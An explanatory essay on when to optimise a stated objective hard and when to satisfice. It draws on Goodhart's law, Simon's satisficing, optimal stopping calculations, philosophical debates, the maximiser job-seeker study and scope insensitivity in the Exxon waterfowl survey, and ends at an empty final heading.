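# When is intensive optimisation appropriate for a stated objective?

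## What does it mean to optimise a stated objective hard?

Optimisation is the search for the option that does best by some standard. The standard might be profit, travel time, an exam mark or a target in a manager's email, and the options might be three suppliers or every legal move in a chess position. Economists traditionally assumed that a rational person optimises in this way. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon described this "economic man" as someone who knows his alternatives, has stable preferences, and can calculate which action will take him highest on his own scale of preferences.

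In practice, people choosing between options have to decide how long to keep looking and whether to accept the highest-scoring one. Optimising hard means comparing a great many options, or searching for them ingeniously, and then taking the one that scores highest. This can find something far better than the first acceptable option, but it can also find something that scores very well and that nobody would want, because the stated objective covered only part of what mattered.

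### Purpose and search

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Don't Over-Optimize Things*, splits making something as good as possible into two stages. The first is reflection on the purpose, which means working out what the thing is for and what counts as good in that context. The second is the search for the option or options that best serve that purpose. He argues that only the search feels like optimising, and by "over-optimization" he means too much of the search.

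Reflection usually ends in a *stated objective*, the goal as someone has written it down or measures it, which is used to score the options. *True value* is how good an option is by everything the chooser cares about, stated or not. Cotton-Barratt illustrates the gap between them with a deliberately silly example. Alice, a busy executive, has to get from one important meeting to another in a nearby city, and she will be late for the second whatever happens. Her assistant Bob asks what to optimise for. She tells him to get her there as fast as possible, imagining that he will work out whether a taxi or a train is quicker.

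Bob first compares a taxi with the train. The taxi takes about 90 minutes. The train takes 60, plus ten at each end and a 20-minute wait for the right one. That makes 100 minutes, so the taxi is faster. Most assistants would now book the taxi, but Bob is eager to prove himself and keeps looking.

| Bob's plan | Time | What Alice would mind |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 100 minutes | Little |
| Taxi | 90 minutes | Little |
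| Helicopter from a helipad to the hotel roof | 65 minutes | The bill |
| A driver who ignores the speed limit | 60 minutes | Legal and physical risk |
| Speeding driver to the helipad, then the helicopter | 57 minutes | The bill and both risks |
| Helicopter from the nearest open ground, with or without the owners' permission | Under 55 minutes | More of the same |
| Private jet from a cleared street, then a parachute jump onto the hotel roof, strapped to an instructor | No figure | Nearly everything |

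The right-hand column reflects two facts that, in Cotton-Barratt's account, Bob could have learned by asking Alice. She starts to care about budget once it reaches thousands of dollars, and she really does not want legal or physical risk.

Bob's first helicopter plan saves 25 minutes over the taxi, and the next three plans save roughly five, three and two more. But most of these gains come from dropping things Alice took for granted: that drivers obey the speed limit, helicopters leave from helipads and aircraft use runways. Bob had ruled out the private jet early on because the journey was too short, and he goes back to it only once he stops caring about proper airfields. Even if planning took Bob no effort, Alice would still be worse off with the parachute than with the taxi.

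The taxi and the train had another advantage. They came to Bob's mind first because they are common, and they are common because they are often good choices. Many travellers have already weighed price, comfort, safety and the law, and the common ways to reach the next city reflect their judgments. Bob benefited from those judgments, without having to know them, by starting with the usual options. He lost that benefit when he moved on to plans that no ordinary traveller had tried.

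One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post doubted that the measure was at fault, and imagined Bob's frantic search leading him to step back and see a better answer, in which the driver keeps to a safe speed and Alice joins the introductions by video. That could well happen, but a video call doesn't get Alice there any sooner, so Bob can count it as an answer only after deciding that the point was for her to take part in the meeting. The search would have prompted him to go back to the purpose. A reader of the copy of *Don't Over-Optimize Things* on the discussion site LessWrong compared Bob to an engineer who tunes a control system for speed and gives up stability, which increasingly raises the risk of catastrophic failure. This is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's account, since the chance of a crash is one of the things that "as fast as possible" leaves out.

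### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In this story, travel time is a *proxy*, meaning a measure that stands in for true value and may diverge from it. People often adopt proxies because they cannot score options on the real goal. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon describes a case he met in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. Their two heads appeared to agree on the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could measure how much a dollar spent on either side added to the shared aim. So the works administrator judged spending by how it served the playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator by how it served the playground as a place where children play with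 adult guidance. Each had replaced a goal he could not connect to actions with a tangible subgoal.

David Johnston, another commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post, went further, arguing that people can only optimise proxies. In his view, a chooser specifies a proxy and a set of plans, then searches for the plan that scores best on that proxy. How good that plan turns out to be is a separate question.

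A little notation makes the relation exact. Write G for an option's true value and M for its score on the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the basic model

M = G + ξ,

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the score and the true value. Once both sit on a common scale, the equation holds by definition, and all the interest lies in how ξ behaves among the options with the highest scores. In Bob's case M rises as travel time falls. For the taxi ξ is small. For the parachute it is enormous, since the plan earns a very high score and is worth very little to Alice.

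*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly selection favours high scores. The simplest gauge is the number of options that the chooser compares before taking the top one: two when Bob weighs taxi against train, seven by the end. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models it as a shrinking top share. Let α be the fraction of options that survive the selection, and q_α the score that an option needs to be among them. The average true value of the survivors is then

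E[G | M ≥ q_α].

Setting α = 1 keeps every option and so applies no optimisation pressure, while α = 0.01 keeps only the top-scoring 1%. Whether hard optimisation helps depends on whether this average rises or falls as α approaches zero.

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with true value once people select for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains a point that her wording leaves out. The regularities Goodhart had in mind are real, not flukes in the data, but they depend heavily on the institutions in force when people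 collected the data. Alice's instruction relied on a regularity of this kind. Among ordinary journeys, with licensed drivers and scheduled trains, the faster one is usually better. Bob's search went outside the arrangements that made this true.

Optimising a metric too hard can stop helping the goal, or it can damage it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe metrics being used so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines these two outcomes separately. In the weak case, the metric and the goal stop moving together as selection on the metric tightens, so further optimisation does nothing for the goal. In the strong case, the goal falls towards its minimum. The paper also defines cases in which the goal still rises to its maximum, so Goodhart's law is a tendency with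 exceptions. Bob's later plans are an example of the harmful outcome.

Bob would have seen no sign of a problem in his first comparison, because travel time works well as a guide for choosing between a taxi and a train. Anyone who tested Alice's instruction on those two options would have approved it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, makes the general point that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail once the optimisation is strong enough to reach a very different range of options.

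### Stopping at good enough

The obvious alternative for Bob is to stop at the taxi. Simon developed a theory of this kind of choice. In 1955 he argued that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations attributed to economic man. Instead, they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, he has to answer each before he sees the next, and he takes the first that is at least $15,000. Simon borrowed the term *aspiration level* from psychology for the dividing line. This report calls it the *threshold*, the score at which the chooser stops. The threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

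Simon introduced the word *satisficing* in 1956 and defined the procedure in his Nobel lecture. The chooser forms an aspiration about how good an option he should find, then stops searching and takes the first one that meets it.

Looking for a good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried such a procedure on two middle-game chess positions. A position has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 to find a good move.

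Suppose Bob had set a threshold of two hours, seen that the taxi takes 90 minutes, and booked it. This would have worked, but only because he checked the taxi early. The parachute also gets Alice there in under two hours, so if it had been first on his list, he would have chosen it. A satisficer who uses a flawed proxy therefore depends on sensible options turning up first. Bob could protect himself better by also requiring that the plan cost under a thousand dollars and break no laws. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) describes satisficing this way, as meeting aspirations along every dimension, and points out that the chooser then doesn't have to measure everything on one common scale. Bob would not need to know how many dollars a minute is worth, but he would still need to reflect on the purpose to recognise that dollars and laws matter to Alice.

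Simon and Cotton-Barratt recommend stopping early for different reasons. Simon's satisficer accepts a good-enough option "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice", since no one can compute the best option. On this account, a satisficer with unlimited knowledge and computing power would have no reason to stop early. Cotton-Barratt proposes stopping at the first pretty good option, or choosing by feel from a set of them, to guard against an objective that Bob has only half understood. Better tools would make Bob's problem worse, because he would reach the parachute sooner.

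### Three conditions for searching hard

Cotton-Barratt does not advise against optimising in general. He lists three circumstances in which a lot of it is particularly good:

1. The chooser has a very clear understanding of the purpose, and would get little if anything out of further reflection.
2. The chooser does not know how much the options vary in how well they perform at the purpose as currently understood.
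3. The chooser is using the search to generate possibilities, without a commitment to go with the top options even if they seem dumb.

His example of a clear purpose is the final of a chess competition with a large cash prize. The player should try to win, she knows all the rules, and she would gain nothing by spending an hour thinking about what the game is really for. He also gives a rougher test, which is whether someone has thought a lot about the purpose and about how pursuing the measure could go wrong, and is still not too worried. Passing it is a sign that a lot of optimisation is a good idea, but Bob had done none of that thinking.

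The condition about variation applies when someone doesn't know whether the options vary a lot. Someone who knows that every route takes between 85 and 95 minutes can take the first one and lose ten minutes at most. Someone who knows that the routes differ tenfold has a reason to search, but can already see what is at stake. A person with no idea of the spread has to look around to find out how much they would lose by stopping early. Cotton-Barratt worries about what happens when such a person settles for the first decent option and is also prone to *scope insensitivity*, the habit of responding almost equally to outcomes that differ greatly in size. He writes that some options are hundreds of times better than others on crucial dimensions.

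Bob met this condition when he began. He did not know how far travel times could fall, so it was reasonable to look beyond the taxi. After a few enquiries he knew that they ranged from 100 minutes down to about 55, less than a factor of two, so he had largely lost this reason to keep looking. The condition had never given him a reason to book whatever came top, because it is about variation in performance at the purpose *as currently understood*, which for Bob meant minutes. Johnston urged some caution even where the apparent differences span many orders of magnitude, because results that sensitive to the things the chooser has taken into account may also be quite sensitive to the things left out.

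Cotton-Barratt does not say whether one of these circumstances is enough or whether a chooser needs all three. Bob's case partly answers this, because not knowing the spread justified his search but didn't justify putting Alice on the jet. If he had treated the search as a source of possibilities, he could have compiled the same seven plans and brought them to her. She would have rejected the parachute immediately, and Bob would have learned what she thinks about risk before he booked anything.

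## Is satisficing a rival to optimising or a way of doing it?

In Simon's example, a man sells his house to the first person who offers at least $15,000. He may have worked out that waiting for a better offer would cost more than it would bring. Or he may just be content with $15,000, and would accept it even if he also had a firm offer of $16,000. An optimiser could agree that waiting isn't worthwhile, but would take the $16,000 if both offers were available.

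Philosophers call satisficing *instrumental* when someone stops searching because looking further isn't worth the effort, and *genuine* when someone takes a lesser option despite knowing of a better one that would take no more effort to get. *We Are Optimizers*, a critical review of the philosophical arguments, describes the genuine satisficer as someone who would stop searching even if they had no better use for the time saved.

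### What one more offer is worth

Suppose offers for the house arrive one at a time, and waiting for each one costs the seller a fixed amount c. Each offer X is drawn independently from the same distribution, which he knows. He can stop at any time and take the current offer. Several mathematicians solved this problem in 1960 and 1961, and the solution takes only a few lines.

Let z be what the seller can expect to end up with, after paying for further search, if he refuses the present offer and searches as well as possible from then on. The money he has already spent is gone whatever he does, and the next offer comes from the same distribution as the last one, so z is the same at every stage. He should therefore accept any offer above z and refuse any offer below it. If he carries on, he pays c, sees a new offer X, and then has the better of X and z. That gives

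z = E[max(X, z)] − c,

where E stands for the average over all possible offers. Subtracting z from both sides and rearranging gives

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds z, counting the excess as zero when the offer falls short. It shrinks as z rises, so only one value of z satisfies the equation. At that value, the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of getting it. The answer is the same whether or not the seller can go back to offers he has refused, because they were all below z and z never changes.

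If offers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the next offer exceeds z with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected excess is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c = 0.01 gives 1 − z = √0.02, or about 0.14, so z is about 0.86. Roughly one offer in seven is that high, so the seller will see about seven on average before he sells.

With a threshold of t, the seller on average sees 1/(1 − t) offers and sells for (1 + t)/2.

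| Threshold | Offers seen, on average | Average sale | Average sale minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 0.86 | 7.1 | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −0.005 |

This seller optimised when he chose his threshold, picking 0.86 because it has the highest figure in the last column. Anyone watching him apply it would call him a satisficer. A wider spread of offers would raise the best threshold, because a lucky draw would then beat it by more.

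The seller with a threshold of 0.99 gets the highest price in the table but spends all of it on searching. He optimises the sale price, whereas the seller with a threshold of 0.86 optimises what he keeps after search costs.

### When nobody knows the distribution

The derivation assumed that the seller knows how likely each offer is. Without that knowledge he cannot calculate the expected excess, and a fixed threshold may no longer be the right kind of rule.

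Suppose a seller knows only that the local market is either slack or hot. In a slack market, each offer is equally likely to be $100,000 or $110,000. In a hot one, each is equally likely to be $150,000 or $200,000. Waiting for another offer costs $5,000. If the first offer is $110,000, he learns that the market is slack and that he will never do better, so he should accept. If it is $150,000, he learns that the market is hot. Another offer then has an even chance of bringing $50,000 more, which is worth $25,000 on average, so he should wait. No single threshold for accepting offers is right for him, because he should accept $110,000 but refuse $150,000.

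This seller could still do the calculation because he knew there were only two possible markets and what each paid. Real sellers know much less, and finding out takes time and money. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, credits Simon with the complaint that maximising strategies need information people often lack. On Schmidtz's account, the optimiser decides whether to stop by multiplying the probability of finding something better by the utility of finding it, then comparing the result with the cost of looking. With the uniform offers above, a 0.14 chance of gaining about 0.07 is worth about 0.01, which is the cost of a draw. A satisficer needs neither figure, since she only has to judge whether the offer in hand is good enough. She may stop at the same point as the optimiser, but for a different reason and using different information.

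Schmidtz uses choosing a toothpaste as an example of a search that isn't worth optimising. A shopper could compare brands until looking further is no longer worth the effort, but to find that point she would need to know the chance that a better toothpaste exists, and that isn't worth finding out. An optimiser might object that she only needs to know *roughly* when to stop. Schmidtz replies that this is his point, because she is then satisficing about when to stop.

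The table partly supports him. Any threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 loses less than 0.01 compared with the best one, so a rough guess can be nearly as good as the exact answer. A seller who doesn't know the distribution can reach that range by adjusting the threshold along the way, as Simon described, but he isn't guaranteed to, and he would do very badly if he stuck to 0.99.

### Local and global aims

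Even with better information, a person might have good reason not to look for the best house, because house-hunting competes with other goals for time and energy. Schmidtz distinguishes a *local* optimum, the best outcome in one part of life such as housing or a career, from a *global* optimum, the best outcome for life as a whole. A global optimiser will therefore limit house-hunting, and Schmidtz calls satisficing "a big part of a global optimizer's daily routine".

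Someone looking for a house could limit the effort, by looking for a month and then taking the best house she has seen. Or she could limit what she insists on finding, by stopping at the first satisfactory house. Most of the people Schmidtz asked said they would set a time limit, but they didn't think it irrational to settle for a satisfactory house. People can also change strategy during the search. If someone finds a satisfactory house within five minutes, she may conclude that she had been too pessimistic, raise her threshold and keep looking.

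Schmidtz suspects that the more concrete a local goal is, the more reason there is to satisfice. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. He bought the first house he saw, which scored exactly 85%. This is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's view that a very clear purpose favours a lot of optimisation, because the two involve different kinds of clarity. Rosenberg knew what would satisfy him, so he could easily recognise a house worth stopping at. Cotton-Barratt's chess finalist knows that nothing beyond winning matters, which makes it safe to keep searching for a stronger move. Someone who has both kinds of clarity still has to ask how much better the best option is likely to be, which is why Schmidtz calls the stakes "crucial".

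Sometimes there is no best option. Schmidtz borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that keeps improving, so waiting one more day is always better. If he always takes the better option, he never drinks it. He can't justify choosing any particular day over the next, but he can justify picking some day, because otherwise he would wait for ever. He has to stop at an arbitrary point, however good he is at optimising.

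In all these cases satisficing serves some larger aim. Schmidtz accepts that it can therefore have only instrumental value, because a satisficer gives up the chance of something better and needs a reason to do so.

### Taking less when more is free

The philosopher Michael Slote thought it could be rational to settle for less without any such reason. In his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, he describes a man who is moving and has to sell his house. The man wants a good price, not the best one, and he accepts a suitable offer immediately, although he could wait a few days for a higher one at no cost or risk. He does this because he is moderate in what he wants, not because he is anxious or dislikes haggling. Slote also describes a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but doesn't want to be as good a lawyer as she can be.

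The plausibility of satisficing may depend on the kind of value at stake. *satisficing and substantive values* (2014) describes satisficing with a fixed, absolute threshold as very attractive when the value is subjective, such as a person's own happiness. In one of Slote's cases, someone turns down a snack that would do him some good, and few people would call that irrational. The paper points out that a formal principle can be plausible for one set of values and not for another. Its example is Nietzsche's view that society should maximise the excellence of its most excellent members, which is at least intelligible, whereas maximising the happiness of the happiest has no appeal at all.

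Slote's critics focus on cases where the chooser has both options available at once. Philip Pettit replied to him in 1984 that whatever makes an option better is also a reason to choose it. Schmidtz makes the same argument with two satisfactory offers that arrive together, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer by saying that it is satisfactory, because the higher one is too. Schmidtz also offers an explanation for why the man who sells early seems so sensible. People's intuitions come from the real housing market, where refusing a good offer is risky, and they may still reflect that risk even when Slote stipulates that there is none.

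Slote answered that rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. Someone who grabs a blouse from her wardrobe may be unable to say why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees that she isn't irrational, but he thinks this is because she is late for a train and has sensibly decided not to deliberate about blouses. Her case doesn't show that it would be rational to see that one of two blouses is clearly better and put on the other.

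Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing* (2015), states the difficulty as a choice between two rules. A general rule would let people choose any option above some threshold simply because it is good enough. It would then be fine to take the worse of two ice creams with the same price and calories, which is hard to believe. A restricted rule would let people settle for good enough only in certain situations, such as when holding out for more would bring weeks of anxiety. This is far more plausible, but an optimiser can accept it while still optimising, by treating the anxiety as a reason not to hold out.

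This may seem too quick, because intuitively a seller is free to stop at a good price or hold out for a bit more, whereas optimising seems to demand one particular stopping point. Tenenbaum thinks the optimiser can explain this too, because a good rule of thumb may not distinguish between nearby prices, and most people have no exact rate at which they trade profit against convenience.

Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks that one kind of satisficing is not a way of optimising. He starts from ends that people pursue over a long time and never fully specify. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon, but she has not settled which one, by when or how fast. She has to pursue this through a long series of actions, while doing many other things in between. Missing any single training run will hardly ever decide whether she succeeds, though missing nearly all of them will. Tenenbaum argues that people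 have to satisfice in such contexts because maximising is impossible. If he is right, satisficing is a rival to optimising there. But the argument depends on the end being indeterminate, and someone who has written down a numerical score and a list of options has removed most of the indeterminacy.

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing* (2017), defends genuine satisficing more directly. He considers *transparent* situations, in which the chooser knows every option and how they rank. She might still knowingly pass over the best option because of a *countervailing consideration*, something else she cares about that counts against it. The best option might violate someone's rights, for example, or leave her family worse off. Tucker calls passing it over for such a reason motivated submaximisation, and thinks it is widely accepted. A genuine satisficer has no countervailing consideration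 and aims at the good enough purely for its own sake.

Tucker concludes that nearly all existing defences of satisficing, including Slote's, actually defend motivated submaximisation. Slote holds that people always have a reason to choose the best, but that the moderate person's lack of need for more can outweigh that reason.

The critics' argument has two premises:

1. If one option is better than another, there is some reason to choose it over the other.
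2. If there is a reason to choose one option over another, choosing the other is appropriate only with a countervailing consideration.

Tucker accepts that betterness always provides a reason, but he denies that we must act on every reason that isn't outweighed. Some reasons *require*, meaning that it is wrong to ignore them unless something else outweighs them. Others merely *justify*, meaning that we may act on them or not. He suggests that improvements to a person's life are required until she is well off, and merely justified after that. Someone choosing between nine million units of well-being and nine million and one could then take the nine million, even with no competing reason to do so.

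This shows that genuine satisficing is a coherent position, which is all Tucker claims. He describes the result as a stalemate, with no good argument on either side. His complaint that the critics assume their second premise instead of proving it seems fair, but his own suggestion about where requiring stops is also an assumption. It won't persuade a critic who finds it strange to throw away a unit of well-being when keeping it involves no sacrifice.

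### Five firm offers

*We Are Optimizers* gives a cleaner test than the usual house sale. Moe has five offers, each 20% higher than the one before. He knows all five, every buyer will wait, and he cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360.

Instrumental satisficing gives him no reason to take the fourth offer. He has no search costs left (c = 0), so the stopping rule sets the threshold at the highest possible offer. Schmidtz would tell him to take the fifth. Tenenbaum's restricted rule does not apply, since there is no anxiety or delay to avoid. Tenenbaum's argument from indeterminate ends doesn't support taking the fourth either, because the five prices are exact and there is only one decision to make.

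Suppose Moe says that he needed only $150,000. The fourth and fifth offers both pass that threshold, so it gives him no reason to choose the fourth over the fifth. If he prefers the fourth to the third because it is higher, he should prefer the fifth to the fourth for the same reason. *We Are Optimizers* acknowledges that simply telling Moe the fifth offer gives him better reasons would assume the conclusion, because he denies that it does. The paper argues instead that he must justify choosing the fourth without appealing to price, and that he has nothing else to appeal to.

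Slote would let Moe take the fourth offer if Moe is a moderate man. *We Are Optimizers* objects that if a choice is reasonable whenever it fits the chooser's outlook, calling it rational means almost nothing. On that view, someone going blind from overwork would be rational to carry on if he were greedy enough. Tucker's proposal would also allow the fourth offer if $172,800 leaves Moe well off, but probably not if he owes $200,000 on the house.

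Suppose instead that the fourth buyer is a friend, and that Moe would like her to have the house. Most people would then find the choice reasonable, but price is now an incomplete proxy for what Moe values, and the fourth offer may be the best option by true value. The same paper treats a holiday example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan in this way. Greenspan was on the Italian Riviera when someone offered her the chance to go to Rome. She would have been happier there, but she stayed where she was. Suppose she had seven days left, and that Rome would give her 12 units of enjoyment a day and the Riviera 10. Going to Rome would take a day of travel and subtract two units for the hassle, so it comes to 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying on the Riviera, at 7 × 10. These numbers are invented, so they show only that contentment *could* be optimising, and how easily someone who looks at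 a single measure can mistake one for the other.

Someone can therefore reject the option that scores highest on a stated objective and still agree that it is rational to choose the best. Further search may not be worth the resources it takes, or the objective may leave out something that matters. If neither is true and the scores are accurate, as with Moe's five offers, the case for choosing a lower-scoring option depends on a philosophical possibility for which even Tucker has no positive argument.

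### Job seekers who wanted the best

Psychologists have treated wanting the best as a personality trait and have asked whether it benefits people. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, followed students from 11 American colleges and universities who were looking for jobs in their final year. In November 2001, 548 of them answered 11 questions about how they make choices, such as whether they often check other radio stations while listening to something they quite like. The researchers surveyed them again in February and May 2002. They split the group at the median score, calling the higher scorers maximisers and the lower scorers satisficers.

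| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job (out of 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November (out of 9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May (out of 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximisers' salaries were 20% higher, but they were less satisfied and more stressed, worried and regretful. These differences remained when the researchers controlled for sex, age, university rank, subject and grades. Each extra point on the nine-point maximising scale was associated with $2,630 more in salary and, at a given salary, with satisfaction 0.43 points lower.

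These are correlations, because nobody assigned students to search hard or to settle. Maximisers were somewhat more likely to be men and to attend top-15 universities, and both were associated with higher pay. The controls adjust only for the differences they measure, which don't include ambition. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the salary and satisfaction results rest on roughly 125 of the 548 students who began the study. Students who had finished their search by May were younger and richer and had better grades than those who hadn't.

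The students rated jobs they had accepted but not yet started, so the study measured how they felt about their choice, not how they liked the work. Iyengar and colleagues trace much of the dissatisfaction to dwelling on other options, partly because students who wished they had pursued more jobs were less satisfied. But that wish is close to a report of dissatisfaction, and the researchers measured both in the same survey. Maximisers also felt worse in November, early in the search. The researchers argue that a gloomy disposition cannot be the whole explanation, because the link with dwelling on other options remained after they controlled for those early feelings.

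The study found no significant link between maximising and the number of interviews or offers, which gives little support to the stopping-rule explanation that maximisers earned more because they held out through more offers. Maximisers relied more on outside sources such as company rankings, family advice and comparison with their peers, which accounted for part of the difference in pay. The researchers suggest that such sources may lead people to prioritise what others value. If so, some maximisers may have ended up with better salaries but worse colleagues or working conditions, which the study didn't measure. Their lower satisfaction could then be an accurate judgment of the job.

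Psychologists have since disputed what the scale measures. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* reports a reliability of only 0.6 for its 11 items, which means that answers to them correlate rather weakly. One item asks whether the person struggles to find clothes that she really loves. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* defines maximisation as the goal of making the best choice, and someone could struggle to find clothes without having that goal. Scores on a scale that mixes the goal with difficulty in choosing are likely to correlate with unhappiness, because difficulty in choosing is itself unpleasant. Some researchers who built scales around the goal alone found little or no link with dissatisfaction.

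The psychologists' maximiser also differs from the optimiser in the stopping problem. Iyengar and colleagues illustrate the maximiser with a viewer who flicks through 400 television channels for the best programme and has little time left to watch it. An optimiser who accounted for the time spent checking each channel would have stopped much sooner.

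## How much is lost by stopping early when options differ widely?

Suppose a company can test as many product ideas as it likes but will launch only one. Each test costs £0.5 million and shows exactly what the idea is worth, and the average idea is worth £3 million. To decide when to stop testing, the company also needs to know how widely the ideas vary in value, because that determines how much it would give up by launching the first decent one.

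### The same average with a different tail

Suppose first that the ideas' values follow an *exponential* distribution with a mean of £3 million. The share of ideas that qualify then halves with every extra £2.1 million the company requires.

Now suppose the ideas' values follow a *Pareto* distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.5. The share of ideas worth more than x is 1/x^1.5, so quadrupling x always divides the share by eight. The mean is again 3, but this distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate totals or maxima. One Pareto idea in 64 is worth more than £16 million, and together these ideas account for a quarter of all the value. In the exponential case, only one idea in 207 is worth that much, and these ideas account for about 3% of the value.

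The best threshold z is the one at which the expected gain from another test equals its cost, as it was for the house seller. For the exponential, this gives

3e^(−z/3) = 0.5, so z = 3 ln 6 ≈ 5.4.

For the Pareto, it gives

2/√z = 0.5, so z = 16.

| In £ million, except where stated | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Average idea | 3 | 3 |
| Median idea | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Best threshold | 5.4 | 16 |
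| Tests needed to reach it, on average | 6 tests | 64 tests |
| Average worth of the idea launched | 8.4 | 48 |
| The same, minus the cost of testing | 5.4 | 16 |
| Net value if the company launches the first above-average idea | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Loss from stopping there | 14% | 60% |

The best net value equals the threshold, z, in both columns because z is what a searcher can expect to end up with by continuing to search, and a company that has not yet tested anything can expect the same.

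If both companies launch the first idea they find worth more than £3 million, the exponential company stops after 2.7 tests on average and loses little. The Pareto company needs 5.2 tests and launches an idea worth £9 million on average. Although that is three times the mean and nearly six times the median, the company has given up 60% of what it could have expected. It is also unlikely to learn this from experience. Simon's satisficer raises her threshold when good options prove easy to find, but only about one in twelve Pareto companies using this policy will find an idea worth more than £16 million before stopping.

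The figure of 16 is an average, and a heavy tail makes averages misleading. The Pareto company that follows the best rule spends an average of £32 million on testing, and about 40% of the time it spends more than its idea turns out to be worth. The rare huge successes make up for these losses. A company that will search only once and would go bankrupt if it lost £20 million has a good reason to stop earlier, which the calculation leaves out.

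If the ideas are close in value, it is a mistake to be even slightly choosy. Suppose they are spread evenly between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. After testing one, the company can gain at most £1 million by carrying on, and under the rule it launches whatever it tests first, for a net £2.5 million on average. If it instead holds out for an above-average idea, the policy that stopped far too early in the Pareto case, it needs two tests on average and nets only £2.25 million.

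### Why the loss is hard to notice

A satisficer often judges whether an option is good enough by how it feels. Scope insensitivity makes this unreliable, because an option that helps a thousand people will feel much like one that helps ten, and both will pass. If she stops at the one that helps ten, she won't feel that she has missed anything.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about preventing bird deaths. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, economists expected the government to claim damages based on *contingent valuation*, which uses surveys of what people would pay for something with no market price. Exxon hired researchers to examine the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to keep migratory waterfowl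 from dying in waste-oil ponds along the Central Flyway, a North American migration route. Each shopper answered one of three versions, which differed in how many birds would be saved.

| Birds saved | People | Average sum offered | Median sum offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

On average, shoppers offered four cents a bird to save 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent a bird to save 200,000. The average total offered did not differ significantly between any of the versions, but individual answers varied so much that the survey could have missed a modest increase. Judging by the published spreads, the true average for 200,000 birds could have been up to about $37 higher than for 2,000, which is far less than a hundredfold increase. Shoppers who had hunted waterfowl would pay more than the others in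 all three versions, so the answers were not random.

Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment on reducing the harm from either small oil spills or all oil spills produced similar results.

Exxon stood to gain from discrediting the method. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the company did not pressure the team or guide its choice of topics, although Desvousges recalls that Exxon sent economists a list of ideas it wanted researched. The funding doesn't account for the results, but it is a reason to look at what other surveys found.

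Defenders of contingent valuation accept that people surveyed sometimes offer about the same amount for more of a good. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* says the dispute is over whether this happens generally, and argues that it probably doesn't. Two large face-to-face surveys from 1994, which used extensive visual aids, found that people would pay more for a larger amount of the good. In 1993, partly because of the bird study, a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had made a scope test a condition of relying on such surveys. Economists then began to argue about how large the increase must be. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) replies to critics, including Desvousges, who had proposed criteria for judging whether an increase is large enough.

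People may also have good reasons for giving flat answers. *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* is part of the research on whether people value each further unit of a natural resource less than the one before. Household budgets matter too, since someone who would give $80 for 2,000 birds cannot give $8,000 for 200,000. But a person deciding where to send a fixed $80 pays the same whichever scheme she chooses, so if she cares about birds at all, she has reason to prefer the one that saves more.

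Boyle's main defence of the shoppers is that each saw only one number. People in shops can compare alternatives, and he reports that surveys which let respondents choose between different levels tend to show more sensitivity to scope. He is probably right, but a satisficer who considers options one at a time has the same problem as the shoppers. She can reduce it by comparing a few options side by side, with the quantities written down, before she decides what counts as good enough.

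### How widely real options differ

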